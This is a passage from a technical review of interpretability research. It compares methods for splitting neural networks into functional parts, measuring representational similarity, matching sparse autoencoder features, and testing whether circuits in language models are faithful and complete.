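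The researchers damaged neurons by patching in activations from the paired prompt, which could have exaggerated the separation. If a grammar neuron had the same activation on both versions of an arithmetic problem, patching would hide its role in arithmetic. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with mean and zero ablation. The effects became much smaller but remained selective. With mean ablation, damaging language neurons lowered scores by 6.2 points on other language tasks and 0.6 on the rest, while damaging physical reasoning neurons lowered scores by 1.8 points on other physical reasoning tasks and 0.6 on the rest. These results are better evidence of separate jobs than the larger figures in the table.

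Tasks in one domain also resemble each other in wording. For example, seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same template. To test whether this could explain the shared neurons, Han and colleagues applied the same method to GPT-2, an old and much smaller model that handles the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones. In GPT-2, language was separate from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly separate from each other. They also measured how similar the prompts were in vocabulary and meaning. Domain still predicted shared neurons after they accounted for this similarity, although the association was weakest when they used the measure that best captures the meaning of whole sentences. Similar wording therefore probably explains some of the sharing, but not all of it.

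The separation is clearest among the most important neurons. When the researchers selected the top 5 per cent instead of the top 0.1 per cent, tasks in the same domain shared 14.1 per cent of their neurons and tasks in different domains shared 10.2 per cent. Damaging this larger set in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43.0 points within a domain, but also by 16.6 points in other domains. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that circuits of individual neurons were more specific. Large language models seem to contain small sets of neurons with fairly separate jobs, along with many others that are used for several kinds of task.

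## Comparing the parts with the network's learned features

Han and colleagues chose their tasks before looking for the neurons behind them, so they could only find modules for tasks they had thought of. Researchers can work without a list of tasks by comparing a decomposition with the way the network represents its inputs. If the parts are real, the boundaries between them should fall where the representation changes, or the parts should correspond to features found by a different method. Both comparisons require a measure of similarity, and the result can depend on which measure researchers choose.

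### What drives a unit and what it affects

Two units may be similar because they respond to the same inputs or because they influence the same outputs. Suppose units A and B both respond to fur, but A raises the cat score and B raises the dog score. Unit C responds to whiskers and raises the cat score. A belongs with B if units are grouped by their inputs, but with C if they are grouped by the outputs they influence.

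Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, called these upstream and downstream similarity, and tested whether they lead to the same groups. They used two measures of each kind, ignoring signs:

- **Covariance (upstream):** how far two units' activations rise and fall together over a dataset.
- **Input sensitivity (upstream):** how far small changes to the same pixels alter both units.
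- **Output sensitivity (downstream):** how far small changes to the two units alter the same output scores.
- **Loss Hessian (downstream):** how far one unit's effect on the network's error depends on the other unit's activation.

They computed each measure with and without a rescaling that stops a few highly variable units from dominating, which made eight versions. For each version they looked for the grouping with the highest modularity score, *Q*:

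*Q* = sum over groups of [share of all similarity that lies inside the group − (group's share of all similarity)²]

The squared term is the value expected if similarity were spread at random. For example, four units might form two pairs, with a similarity of 3 within each pair and 0.5 between any other two units. The total is 8, of which 6 lies inside the pairs, and each pair accounts for half of the total. *Q* is therefore 0.75 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.25. A single group of all four units would score 1 − 1, or 0. Unlike the n-cut, this score does not require researchers to fix the number of groups in advance.

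Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached 80 per cent accuracy. Upstream measures usually grouped the units similarly to one another, as did downstream measures, but the groupings from the two families had little in common. The researchers had expected all the measures to give broadly consistent results.

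They also analysed 500 untrained networks. These networks already showed the split between upstream and downstream groups, which training narrowed slightly. They also showed much of the agreement among downstream measures, so two downstream measures can agree about a network that has learned nothing. Agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training.

Dropout raised *Q* far more than the other kinds of regularisation did, while the number of groups barely changed. Lange and colleagues attribute this to duplicated units, a problem that Hod and colleagues also considered for their clusters.

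These were simple networks, and it is unclear whether digit recognition has a modular solution. Even so, the result makes "these units do the same job" ambiguous. It could mean that the units respond to the same feature or that they serve the same output, and a group of units may do one without the other.

### Comparing whole layers

Researchers can also look for boundaries between layers. To compare two layers, they can measure how far apart each layer's activations are for each pair of inputs, then compare the two sets of distances. This works because both layers process the same inputs. Researchers cannot subtract one layer's activations from the other's, because the layers may have different numbers of units and the fifth unit in one has no particular counterpart in the other.

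Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, did this with the Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance:

GW = minimum over π of Σ (D₁(*i*, *k*) − D₂(*j*, *l*))² × π(*i*, *j*) × π(*k*, *l*)

D₁(*i*, *k*) is the distance between inputs *i* and *k* in the first layer, and D₂(*j*, *l*) is the distance between inputs *j* and *l* in the second. The sum runs over every choice of *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. The matching, π, gives a weight to each pairing of an input in the first layer with an input in the second. If there are *n* equally important inputs, each input's weights add up to 1/*n*. The formula measures how much the two sets of distances disagree under the matching that minimizes that disagreement.

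Suppose a network receives one picture each of a cat, a dog and a car. The first layer has one unit, which outputs 1 for the cat and 0 for the others. The second layer also has one unit, which outputs 1 for the dog and 0 for the others. Because the search covers every matching, it may pair the cat in one layer with the dog in the other.

| Pair of pictures | Distance in first layer | Distance in second layer |
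|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 0 |
| Dog and car | 0 | 1 |

Pairing each picture with itself leaves two distances that differ by 1. Each counts twice in the sum, with a weight of 1/9, so the total is 4/9, or 0.44. Swapping the cat and the dog in the pairing makes all the distances match, so the GW distance is 0, even though one layer sets the cat apart and the other sets the dog apart.

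Two common measures match each picture in one layer with the same picture in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the correlation between the two columns of distances. This correlation would be 1 for identical layers, and here it is −0.5. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in its usual linear form, subtracts each unit's average activation, then multiplies the activations for every pair of pictures to make one table per layer. The score is the cosine similarity between the two tables. Identical layers score 1, and these two score 0.25.

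A difference in scale has the opposite effect. If the second layer instead output 2 for the cat and 0 for the others, it would make the same distinction as the first layer, only more strongly. RSA and CKA would both be 1, but the GW distance would be 0.44.

A low GW distance therefore does not show that two layers represent the same thing. A high GW distance is more informative, because it means that no matching, including the correct one, makes the distances within the two layers agree. But a change of scale alone can also produce a high GW distance.

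Gao and colleagues observed this re-pairing when they examined 16 restaurant and shop reviews in five randomly chosen pairs of layers. The best matching did not pair each review with itself. They present this as a case that simpler distances would handle badly, but the GW distance does not use the correct pairing, which researchers already know because the same review passes through both layers.

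### Blocks of layers in trained networks

Gao and colleagues first tried the method on a transformer whose structure they knew. Its task was a chain of three modular sums:

- *c*₁ = (*a* + *b*) mod 59
- *c*₂ = (*c*₁ + *b*) mod 31
- *c* = (*c*₂ + *b*) mod 17

For *a* = 50 and *b* = 20, the results are 11, 0 and 3. The researchers trained the network one block at a time, freezing each block before training the next, so that the first block produced *c*₁, the second *c*₂ and the third *c*. They then compared each result with 93 internal representations, 31 from each block.

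| Result | Closest representations | GW distance |
|---|---|---|
| *c*₁ | Output of block 1 | 0.02 |
| *c*₂ | Output of block 2 | 0.03 |
| *c* | Outputs of blocks 2 and 3, and seven others | 0.04 |

The method located the first two results correctly but could not tell where the network computed the third.

In most networks, researchers do not know the intermediate results, so Gao and colleagues also compared the 93 representations with each other. They found three main groups and noted that this matches the number of functions. The match is little evidence that the method found the functions, because the groups do not follow the blocks. One group runs from about the 20th representation to the 44th and from the 52nd to the 72nd, so it includes parts of all three blocks. Each block repeats the same sequence of operations, so the method may have grouped representations by operation instead of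 by function.

The results for language are more convincing. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 12 blocks, to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative. Before fine-tuning, the blocks differed little and the model's accuracy was 49.3 per cent, about chance. Afterwards, the first large change came at block 9, and spectral clustering of the distances divided the model into blocks 1–8 and 9–12. During fine-tuning, block 12 began to differ within 300 steps, and blocks 9 to 11 followed over thousands more.

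CKA produced similar groups. It keeps each review paired with itself and ignores overall scale, so neither weakness of the GW distance can explain the boundary. Fine-tuning results also supported the boundary, as accuracy dropped by only 0.04 per cent when blocks 9–12 were fine-tuned instead of blocks 8–12. But the boundary may show only where fine-tuning changed the model, not that blocks 1–8 do one job and blocks 9–12 another. Gao and colleagues mention that other researchers had already found that fine-tuning mostly affects later blocks.

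The evidence is weaker for ResNet9, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The GW distance showed large changes at a few layers, while RSA and CKA showed substantial changes at many layers and no clear blocks. Gao and colleagues favour the GW distance partly because it gives the clearest divisions, and partly because those divisions match the layers where a ship's outline fades from the activations for one picture. One picture is very little evidence, and choosing a measure because it gives the clearest blocks assumes that the network has blocks.

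### Matching parts to SAE features

Distances between layers can suggest where a boundary between parts lies, but not what each part does. To investigate what the parts do, researchers can compare them with features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active the feature is on a given input, and a decoder vector, which the feature contributes when the SAE rebuilds the original activations. The SAE is trained to rebuild the activations accurately with few active features.

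There are two simple ways to score the match between a part and a feature:

- *Activation overlap* is the number of inputs on which both are active, divided by the number on which either is. If a part is active on 20 inputs, a feature on 25, and both on 15, the overlap is 15/30, or 0.5.
- *Cosine similarity* compares directions. It multiplies two vectors number by number, adds up the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. A part's direction could be the vector that its neurons together add to the layer's output.

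When researchers match several parts to features, they usually want to use each feature only once. Suppose part 1 has a similarity of 0.9 with feature X and 0.8 with feature Y, while part 2 has 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. Giving part 1 its best match, X, leaves part 2 with Y, for a total of 1.0. Matching part 1 with Y and part 2 with X gives 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total.

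A large SAE has 100,000 features or more, so some match will always turn up. Researchers can use the same kind of random groups as Hod and colleagues did, as long as they also search the whole SAE for each random group's best match. A best overlap of 0.5 means little if random groups average 0.45. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) compared networks and, as another control, repeated the matching with an SAE of the same design but random weights. This checked whether having more dimensions, with few of them active, was enough to raise the score.

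A module is usually broader than an SAE feature, so researchers may be wrong to expect a one-to-one match. An animal module might contain separate features for fur, whiskers and tails. Researchers can instead check whether each feature stays within one module. In the small cat-and-car network, a feature with the decoder vector (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) lies entirely within the animal group {A, B}. A feature with the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) has 36 per cent of its squared weight in the animal group and 64 per cent in the vehicle group. A random pair of the four units would contain half of a feature's squared weight on average.

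Comparing features from different layers is harder. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, argue that the cosine similarity of decoder vectors is unreliable for distant layers, because each decoder learned to reconstruct different activations. Their method describes each feature by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by how active it is on each. It represents these tokens by the network's activations on them in a single reference layer. It then compares two features by the Wasserstein distance between their weighted collections, which is the least movement needed to turn one into the other.

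For example, one feature might have a weight of 0.75 on "seven" and 0.25 on "eight", while another has 0.5 on each. If the two words are 4 units apart in the reference layer, a quarter of the weight has to move 4 units, so the distance is 1. Unlike activation overlap, this distance is small when two features put their weight on different but nearby tokens. It also uses the tokens' identities, which the GW distance ignores. Cao and colleagues report that matching features by this distance was more accurate than matching them by decoder vectors or with a language model.

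### How stable the features are

Comparing a network's parts with an SAE's features is useful only if another SAE would give roughly the same results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had about 32,000 features and saw the same text in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between the two SAEs, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both runs matched it to the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

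By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia block, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

The figures depend on how researchers build and train the SAEs. Larger SAEs agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. SAEs that penalise the total activation of their features were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of the most active ones (TopK). Earlier researchers found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared in GPT-2, but they used smaller SAEs of the more stable kind.

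Unshared features can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for how well it predicted the feature's activity. The closest available match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Each SAE may therefore find a different selection from a larger set of features that people can describe. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but does not provide a complete list of the features the model uses.

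A part that matches nothing in one SAE might still match something in another. Researchers can reduce this problem by training several SAEs and relying on features that recur, though recurrence shows only that the method is stable. Méloux and colleagues point out that SAEs can also seem to explain untrained networks.

### How superposition lowers similarity scores

Similarity scores can also be low when two sets of units encode exactly the same features. In a simple case from Longon and colleagues, each unit in one network carries a single feature, and each unit in another carries an equal mixture of three uncorrelated features. The best possible correlation between a unit in the first network and a unit in the second is then 1/√3, or 0.58. With mixtures of nine features, it would be 0.33. Correlations are also low when both networks mix features in pairs but the pairs differ. For example,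 a unit for fur and whiskers has a correlation of only 0.5 with a unit for whiskers and ears.

To see whether training leads to such differences, the researchers trained pairs of toy networks from different random starts to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in each pair arranged their shared features differently, and almost no unit had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.5. Matching SAE features instead of units raised the score sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units but lowered it for those with 8, possibly because the two networks had stored few of the same features.

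RSA and CKA are affected too. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, considered two networks that each mix the same *n* uncorrelated features into *m* units at random. They proved that both scores then depend only on how the networks mix the features. For independent random mixtures, the expected score is roughly:

*m* ÷ (*m* + *n*)

Two networks that store the same 1,000 features would score about 0.09 with 100 units each and about 0.33 with 500 units each. In simulations, networks with all their features in common could even score lower than networks with only some in common, if those with all in common packed their features more tightly. Packing features this way need not lose much information, because the original features can be recovered almost perfectly if few are active at a time and there are enough units.

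Liu and colleagues also compared real image models, including DINO and CLIP. For most pairs of models and layers, one model's SAE features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. The researchers take this as a sign of superposition, but the test favours the SAEs because they were trained jointly on both models, partly to rebuild each model's activations from the other's.

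The same calculation applies to two layers of one network. If both layers carry the same features in different mixtures, a low CKA score between them could be mistaken for a boundary between two parts. The effect is probably smaller than the formula implies, because each layer of a transformer adds to a running total that all the layers share, so the mixtures are not independent. Shone and Dunlap provide some evidence for this. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers of a language model, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

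### Whether neurons are already the right units

Individual neurons would be a more stable basis for comparison than SAE features, because they are part of the network and do not depend on the random initialization of a second model. Researchers moved away from them because most neurons seemed impossible to describe. Cammarata recalls two studies from 2023. In one, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in the other, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

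In a new essay, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, including the car circuit that Cammarata helped to find in InceptionV1. On the original reading, later units would recover the car feature from the dog detectors, but according to the essay, none do. The essay also reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were interpretable. After the architecture was improved, with its size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 per cent were.

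The essay's alternative explanation is that neurons grow by adding related meanings. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Anyone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

This explanation is plausible, but it makes the estimate that 90 per cent of poles have one main job harder to test, because a person who expects a connection between two meanings can often think of one. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations one includes, and warns against treating it as precise.

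Checking what a description predicts is a better test than relying on impressions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. Passages written from the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by the removal.

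Random text is an easy comparison because most of it has nothing to do with any given neuron, so the simulation result is the most impressive of these. The simulation result covers only strong activations, which was also the main limitation of feature visualization. Tigges and colleagues reply that weak activations matter little to the model, because zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations raised its prediction error (its loss) by only 2.9 per cent. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

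That model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts, while one shared expert processes every token. The 92.2 per cent figure excludes the shared expert. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept under the same rule from 7.8 to about 18 per cent, according to inneratom-ai. inneratom-ai also found that neurons in two other models of this kind look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

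Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion to Cammarata's by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. The name doesn't appear in an automatic description of the inputs that activate the neuron. This example shows the gap between upstream and downstream similarity, and it may explain why earlier studies, which mostly described inputs, found so few neurons with a clear function.

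In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons seem good enough to serve as reference points, especially for their effect on the output, although a trained tool may be better at recognising a particular kind of input. If superposition is as limited as these studies suggest, it should distort RSA and CKA scores less than the random mixtures do.

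### When both sides come from the same activations

Agreement between a decomposition and a set of features is weaker evidence that the decomposition is real if researchers derived both from the same activations. In the small network, A responds to fur and B to whiskers. Suppose every picture in the dataset has equal amounts of the two. Clustering by activation will put A and B in one group. An SAE will probably learn a single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71), because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. The group and the feature match perfectly, but only because fur and whiskers always occur together in these pictures.

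A teddy bear with a fur value of 3 and no whiskers would expose the problem. The network's activations are (3, 0), but the SAE feature reconstructs them as (1.5, 1.5), which halves the fur value and adds whiskers the bear doesn't have. Researchers can make the comparison more independent by finding the parts on one dataset and the features on another, where properties that occur together in the first dataset occur separately.

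Researchers can also derive the parts and the features from different kinds of information. Clustering based on weights uses no images, so its agreement with SAE features is more informative than agreement from clustering based on activations. It is still not fully independent, because the weights determine the activations. Two units with the same incoming weights will always respond to the same inputs, and both methods will group them together. Comparing upstream groups with downstream features would be a more demanding test. Lange and colleagues found that the two seldom agree, so agreement would be harder to dismiss as a by-product of the method.

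Researchers can repeat this comparison in the untrained and shuffled networks that served as baselines for clustering. If parts and features match just as well in those networks, the match does not depend on learned structure. Méloux and colleagues argue more generally that researchers should test an explanation against explicit alternative accounts of what the network computes.

The most independent check, other than testing the methods on a network with a known, planted structure, is to predict the result of an intervention. Suppose a group of neurons matches SAE features for wheels and headlights. Removing the group should lower the network's car score on pictures where those features are active, and change little on other pictures. Similar activations do not guarantee this result, because later layers may not use the information the group carries.

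## Testing whether a sub-network reproduces the behaviour alone

Removing a group of neurons shows what a network cannot do without them. To test whether a part is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers keep that part and replace everything else. This is the usual test for circuits in language models, and researchers have begun to apply it to vision transformers.

### Running a circuit while replacing everything else

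Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, which together find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. To test the circuit, they ran it alone:

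1. Choose other inputs that lack the information the task requires. Here these were sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, so that no name is the right answer.
2. Run the network on these inputs and average each head's activations.
3. Run the network on the original sentence. Heads in the circuit compute as usual, while every other head outputs its stored average.
4. Compare the output with that of the intact network.

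The averages preserve the information that a name belongs at the end of the sentence, but not which name, so the test covers only the choice between names. The test also left the MLP blocks in place, and the model could not do the task when every MLP block after the first layer was replaced.

Researchers can also define a circuit more precisely, by its connections. Suppose a component receives 4, 1 and −2 from three earlier components on the original input, and 0, 3 and −1 on the replacement input. If the circuit contains only the first connection, the component computes its output from 4 + 3 − 1, or 6, instead of the 3 it would receive in the intact network. The parts that researchers keep therefore have their original weights but may receive different inputs than usual.

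### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. F(M) is the average of this difference for the full model, and F(C) is the average when circuit C runs alone. They used it to define three criteria:

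- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit performs like the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of components in the circuit, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every component *v* in the circuit, there should be some set K of the circuit's other components for which |F(C without K) − F(C without K and *v*)| is large. In other words, each component should matter in at least one situation.

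Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, that each produce a logit difference of 4, and the model outputs the larger of the two. C₁ alone matches the full model, so it is perfectly faithful. But removing all of C₁'s components from both the circuit and the model reduces the circuit's logit difference to 0, while the model still produces 4 through C₂. This gap of 4 shows that C₁ is incomplete.

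The same example shows why the minimality criterion also involves a set K. Removing one essential component of C₁ from the combined circuit doesn't change the score, because C₂ still produces a score of 4. If C₂ is removed first, removing that component lowers the score from 4 to 0.

The indirect-object circuit did well on faithfulness. Its average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87 per cent of it. Completeness was harder to establish because even 26 heads have more than 60 million subsets. The gaps between the circuit and the full model were small when the researchers removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of similar heads, from both. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps, they found some of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference.

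They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, which take over when the main ones fail, and two heads that make the right answer less likely. Its score differed from the full model's by only 0.1, so it was the better circuit by faithfulness alone. The effects of these omissions may have partly cancelled out. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, which is good evidence that faithfulness should not be the only criterion.

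Each component of the larger circuit changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the model's logit difference for some choice of K. This is a weak requirement, because the researchers could choose a favourable K for each component. They acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

The logit difference also leaves out every token except the two names. Many later studies therefore use KL divergence to compare the whole distribution of predictions. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) converts the circuit's divergence, KL, into a score of 1 − KL ÷ KL(cut), where KL(cut) is the divergence when every connection has been replaced. If KL(cut) is 3 and KL is 0.3, the circuit scores 0.9.

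### Strict tests on six circuits

A figure such as 87 per cent does not show whether a circuit is good enough. Shi and colleagues addressed this problem with statistical tests that a circuit either passes or fails. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** On each prompt, the researchers checked whether the circuit or the full model scored higher. If they were equally good, each should win about half the time. A circuit failed if there was significant evidence that its share of wins lay outside the range of 40 to 60 per cent.
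- **Independence.** They removed the circuit and compared the remaining network's scores with the full model's across prompts. If the two sets of scores were related, some information relevant to the task remained outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** They removed one connection at a time and measured the change in the circuit's score. For comparison, they added a random path to the circuit and removed one of the new connections. A circuit failed if there was significant evidence that any of its own connections mattered more than fewer than 90 per cent of the random ones.

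The researchers knew that two of the six circuits were correct, because a compiler called Tracr had turned short programs into those networks' weights.

| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | Reverse a sequence, or compute the proportion of x's so far | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Continue a phrase that appeared earlier | Fail | Pass | Pass |
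| Docstring | Name the next variable in a description of Python code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Name the recipient | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Complete "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These results follow the study's main text, where a tick in the table means a pass, although the table's caption says a tick means the null hypothesis was rejected. The hard-coded circuits pass the equivalence test by design, because their outputs are identical to the full network's and the test cannot be applied to exact ties. The Docstring result is uncertain because, according to an appendix, fewer than half of that circuit's connections stood out from the random ones and the circuit was not minimal.

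Four circuits clearly failed the equivalence test. The induction circuit outscored its model on 3 per cent of prompts, the Greater-Than circuit on 7 per cent, the Docstring circuit on 10 per cent and the indirect-object circuit on 24 per cent. But the test counts how often a circuit outscores its model, not by how much. A circuit that always scored 0.001 below its model would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. The results therefore show that these circuits are not equivalent to their models, but not how much they leave out.

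The independence test can also be too strict. The full model and the remaining network might both give common names higher scores, which would make the two sets of scores related even if the remaining network could not identify the recipient. Passing the test is also inconclusive, because it means only that the test found no significant relationship. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

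The indirect-object circuit passed one minimality test and failed the other because the two tests measure different things. Wang and colleagues looked for any situation in which a head matters, while Shi and colleagues removed a single connection and left the rest of the circuit in place. A connection with a backup can therefore pass the first test and fail the second. Some connections do seem dispensable, however, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the indirect-object circuit's connections and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness.

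### Comparison with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also used more lenient tests that compare a circuit with random ones. They built each random circuit by adding random paths between the network's input and output until the circuit reached a chosen size. They then checked whether the proposed circuit was more faithful than at least 90 per cent of the random circuits.

The induction and Docstring circuits beat random circuits that contained 30 per cent of their models' connections, and the indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits that contained 90 per cent. But random circuits are a weak control for any behaviour that depends on many connections, because a random circuit can fail by missing a single important one. If each connection has a 90 per cent chance of inclusion, a random circuit contains all of a given set of 10 connections about 35 per cent of the time.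 For a set of 100, the chance is about 1 in 38,000.

The control is even weaker when the random circuit is small. Khadka trained a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small and tested it on seven new behaviours. The circuits it found kept between 480 and 1,175 of roughly 32,000 connections, and random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 on all seven behaviours. This shows that not just any circuit of that size would work, but it doesn't show that the program chose the best connections. Comparing each circuit with slightly altered versions of itself would be a more demanding test.

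Removing circuits gave less consistent results. Shi and colleagues found that removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing random connections outside that circuit. This no longer held for the Docstring circuit when they drew the random connections from the whole model. On the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, patching the circuit changed performance more than patching the entire model, but not when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

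### How the score depends on the replacement

The same circuit can receive very different faithfulness scores depending on how researchers replace the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two used the same procedure. It then varies the procedure for the indirect-object circuit, which originally kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference:

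- Replacing connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100 per cent, which means that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.
- Using activations from another sentence instead of averages generally lowered the score.
- Replacing activations at every position in the sentence, instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions, also lowered it.

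A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing its logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so averaging first gives a score of 100 per cent. Dividing first gives 200 per cent on the first prompt and 80 per cent on the second, which average 140 per cent. In the indirect-object experiments, the score varied so much between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

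Some of these differences arise because the procedures test different tasks. In one of the hard-coded networks, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of a given length. The circuit can omit this connection if ablation replaces its activation with one from another input of the same length, but not if ablation sets it to zero, which destroys the position information. Similarly, zero ablation requires the indirect-object circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation over sentences of the same form does not.

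Researchers can therefore justify a replacement only by the behaviour they want to explain. Reporting several scores also helps, because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for building six checks into their software.

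### When replacement distorts the circuit

Replacement can also change what the circuit itself computes. For example, a unit G might output *u* + *v* − 1, or zero if that is negative. On a certain input, *u* and *v* are both 1. A proposed circuit contains G and its connection from *u*, but not the one from *v*.

| What G receives from *v* | Output of G |
|---|---|
| The intact value, 1 | 1 |
| A mean of 0.5 | 0.5 |
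| Zero | 0 |

G's own weights have not changed, but its output has fallen by half or disappeared.

The value used for *v* can change which of two circuits looks better. Suppose a second unit, H, outputs 0.6*u*, and the network adds the outputs of G and H. One circuit keeps G and the other keeps H, with the omitted unit contributing zero. In the intact network G contributes 1 and H contributes 0.6, so G matters more. The circuit with H comes closer to the network's output of 1.6 if *v* is replaced by its mean or by zero, but the circuit with G comes closer if *v* keeps its intact value.

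Whether this is a mistake depends on what *v* does. If *v* carries information about the task, the circuit with G leaves out something it needs and deserves a lower score. But *v* might be 1 on every ordinary input and only set the level at which G responds. Mean ablation would then leave *v* at 1, while zero ablation would lower the circuit's score by setting *v* to 0, which never happens in normal use.

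In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this effect context distortion. They measured how often faithfulness scores favour the wrong circuit by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. For each circuit, they calculated a faithfulness score from KL divergence on 100 prompts and a behaviour score on 100 others. The behaviour score was usually the percentage of answers that matched the full model's, including its mistakes, but for Greater-Than it was the percentage of correct answers. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the lower behaviour score had the higher faithfulness score.

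The behaviour score and the equivalence test measure different things. The published indirect-object circuit scored 99 per cent despite failing the equivalence test. It nearly always predicted the same name as the model, but usually by a smaller margin. The published Docstring circuit scored only 34 per cent, below the average for circuits from three of the four automated methods that Geng and colleagues tried.

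The table covers pairs of circuits that these methods found in trained language models for four tasks: indirect object, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronym completion. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the importance of each connection from gradients, ACDC removes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP learns a mask over the connections.

| Discovery method | Misranked, resampled activations | Average loss in behaviour score for these pairs | Misranked, means | Misranked, zeros |
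|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

With resampled activations, faithfulness scores ranked the behaviourally worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. Choosing at random would misrank about half of the untied pairs. Scores based on logits or probabilities instead of KL divergence did about as badly, so the choice of formula does not explain the problem.

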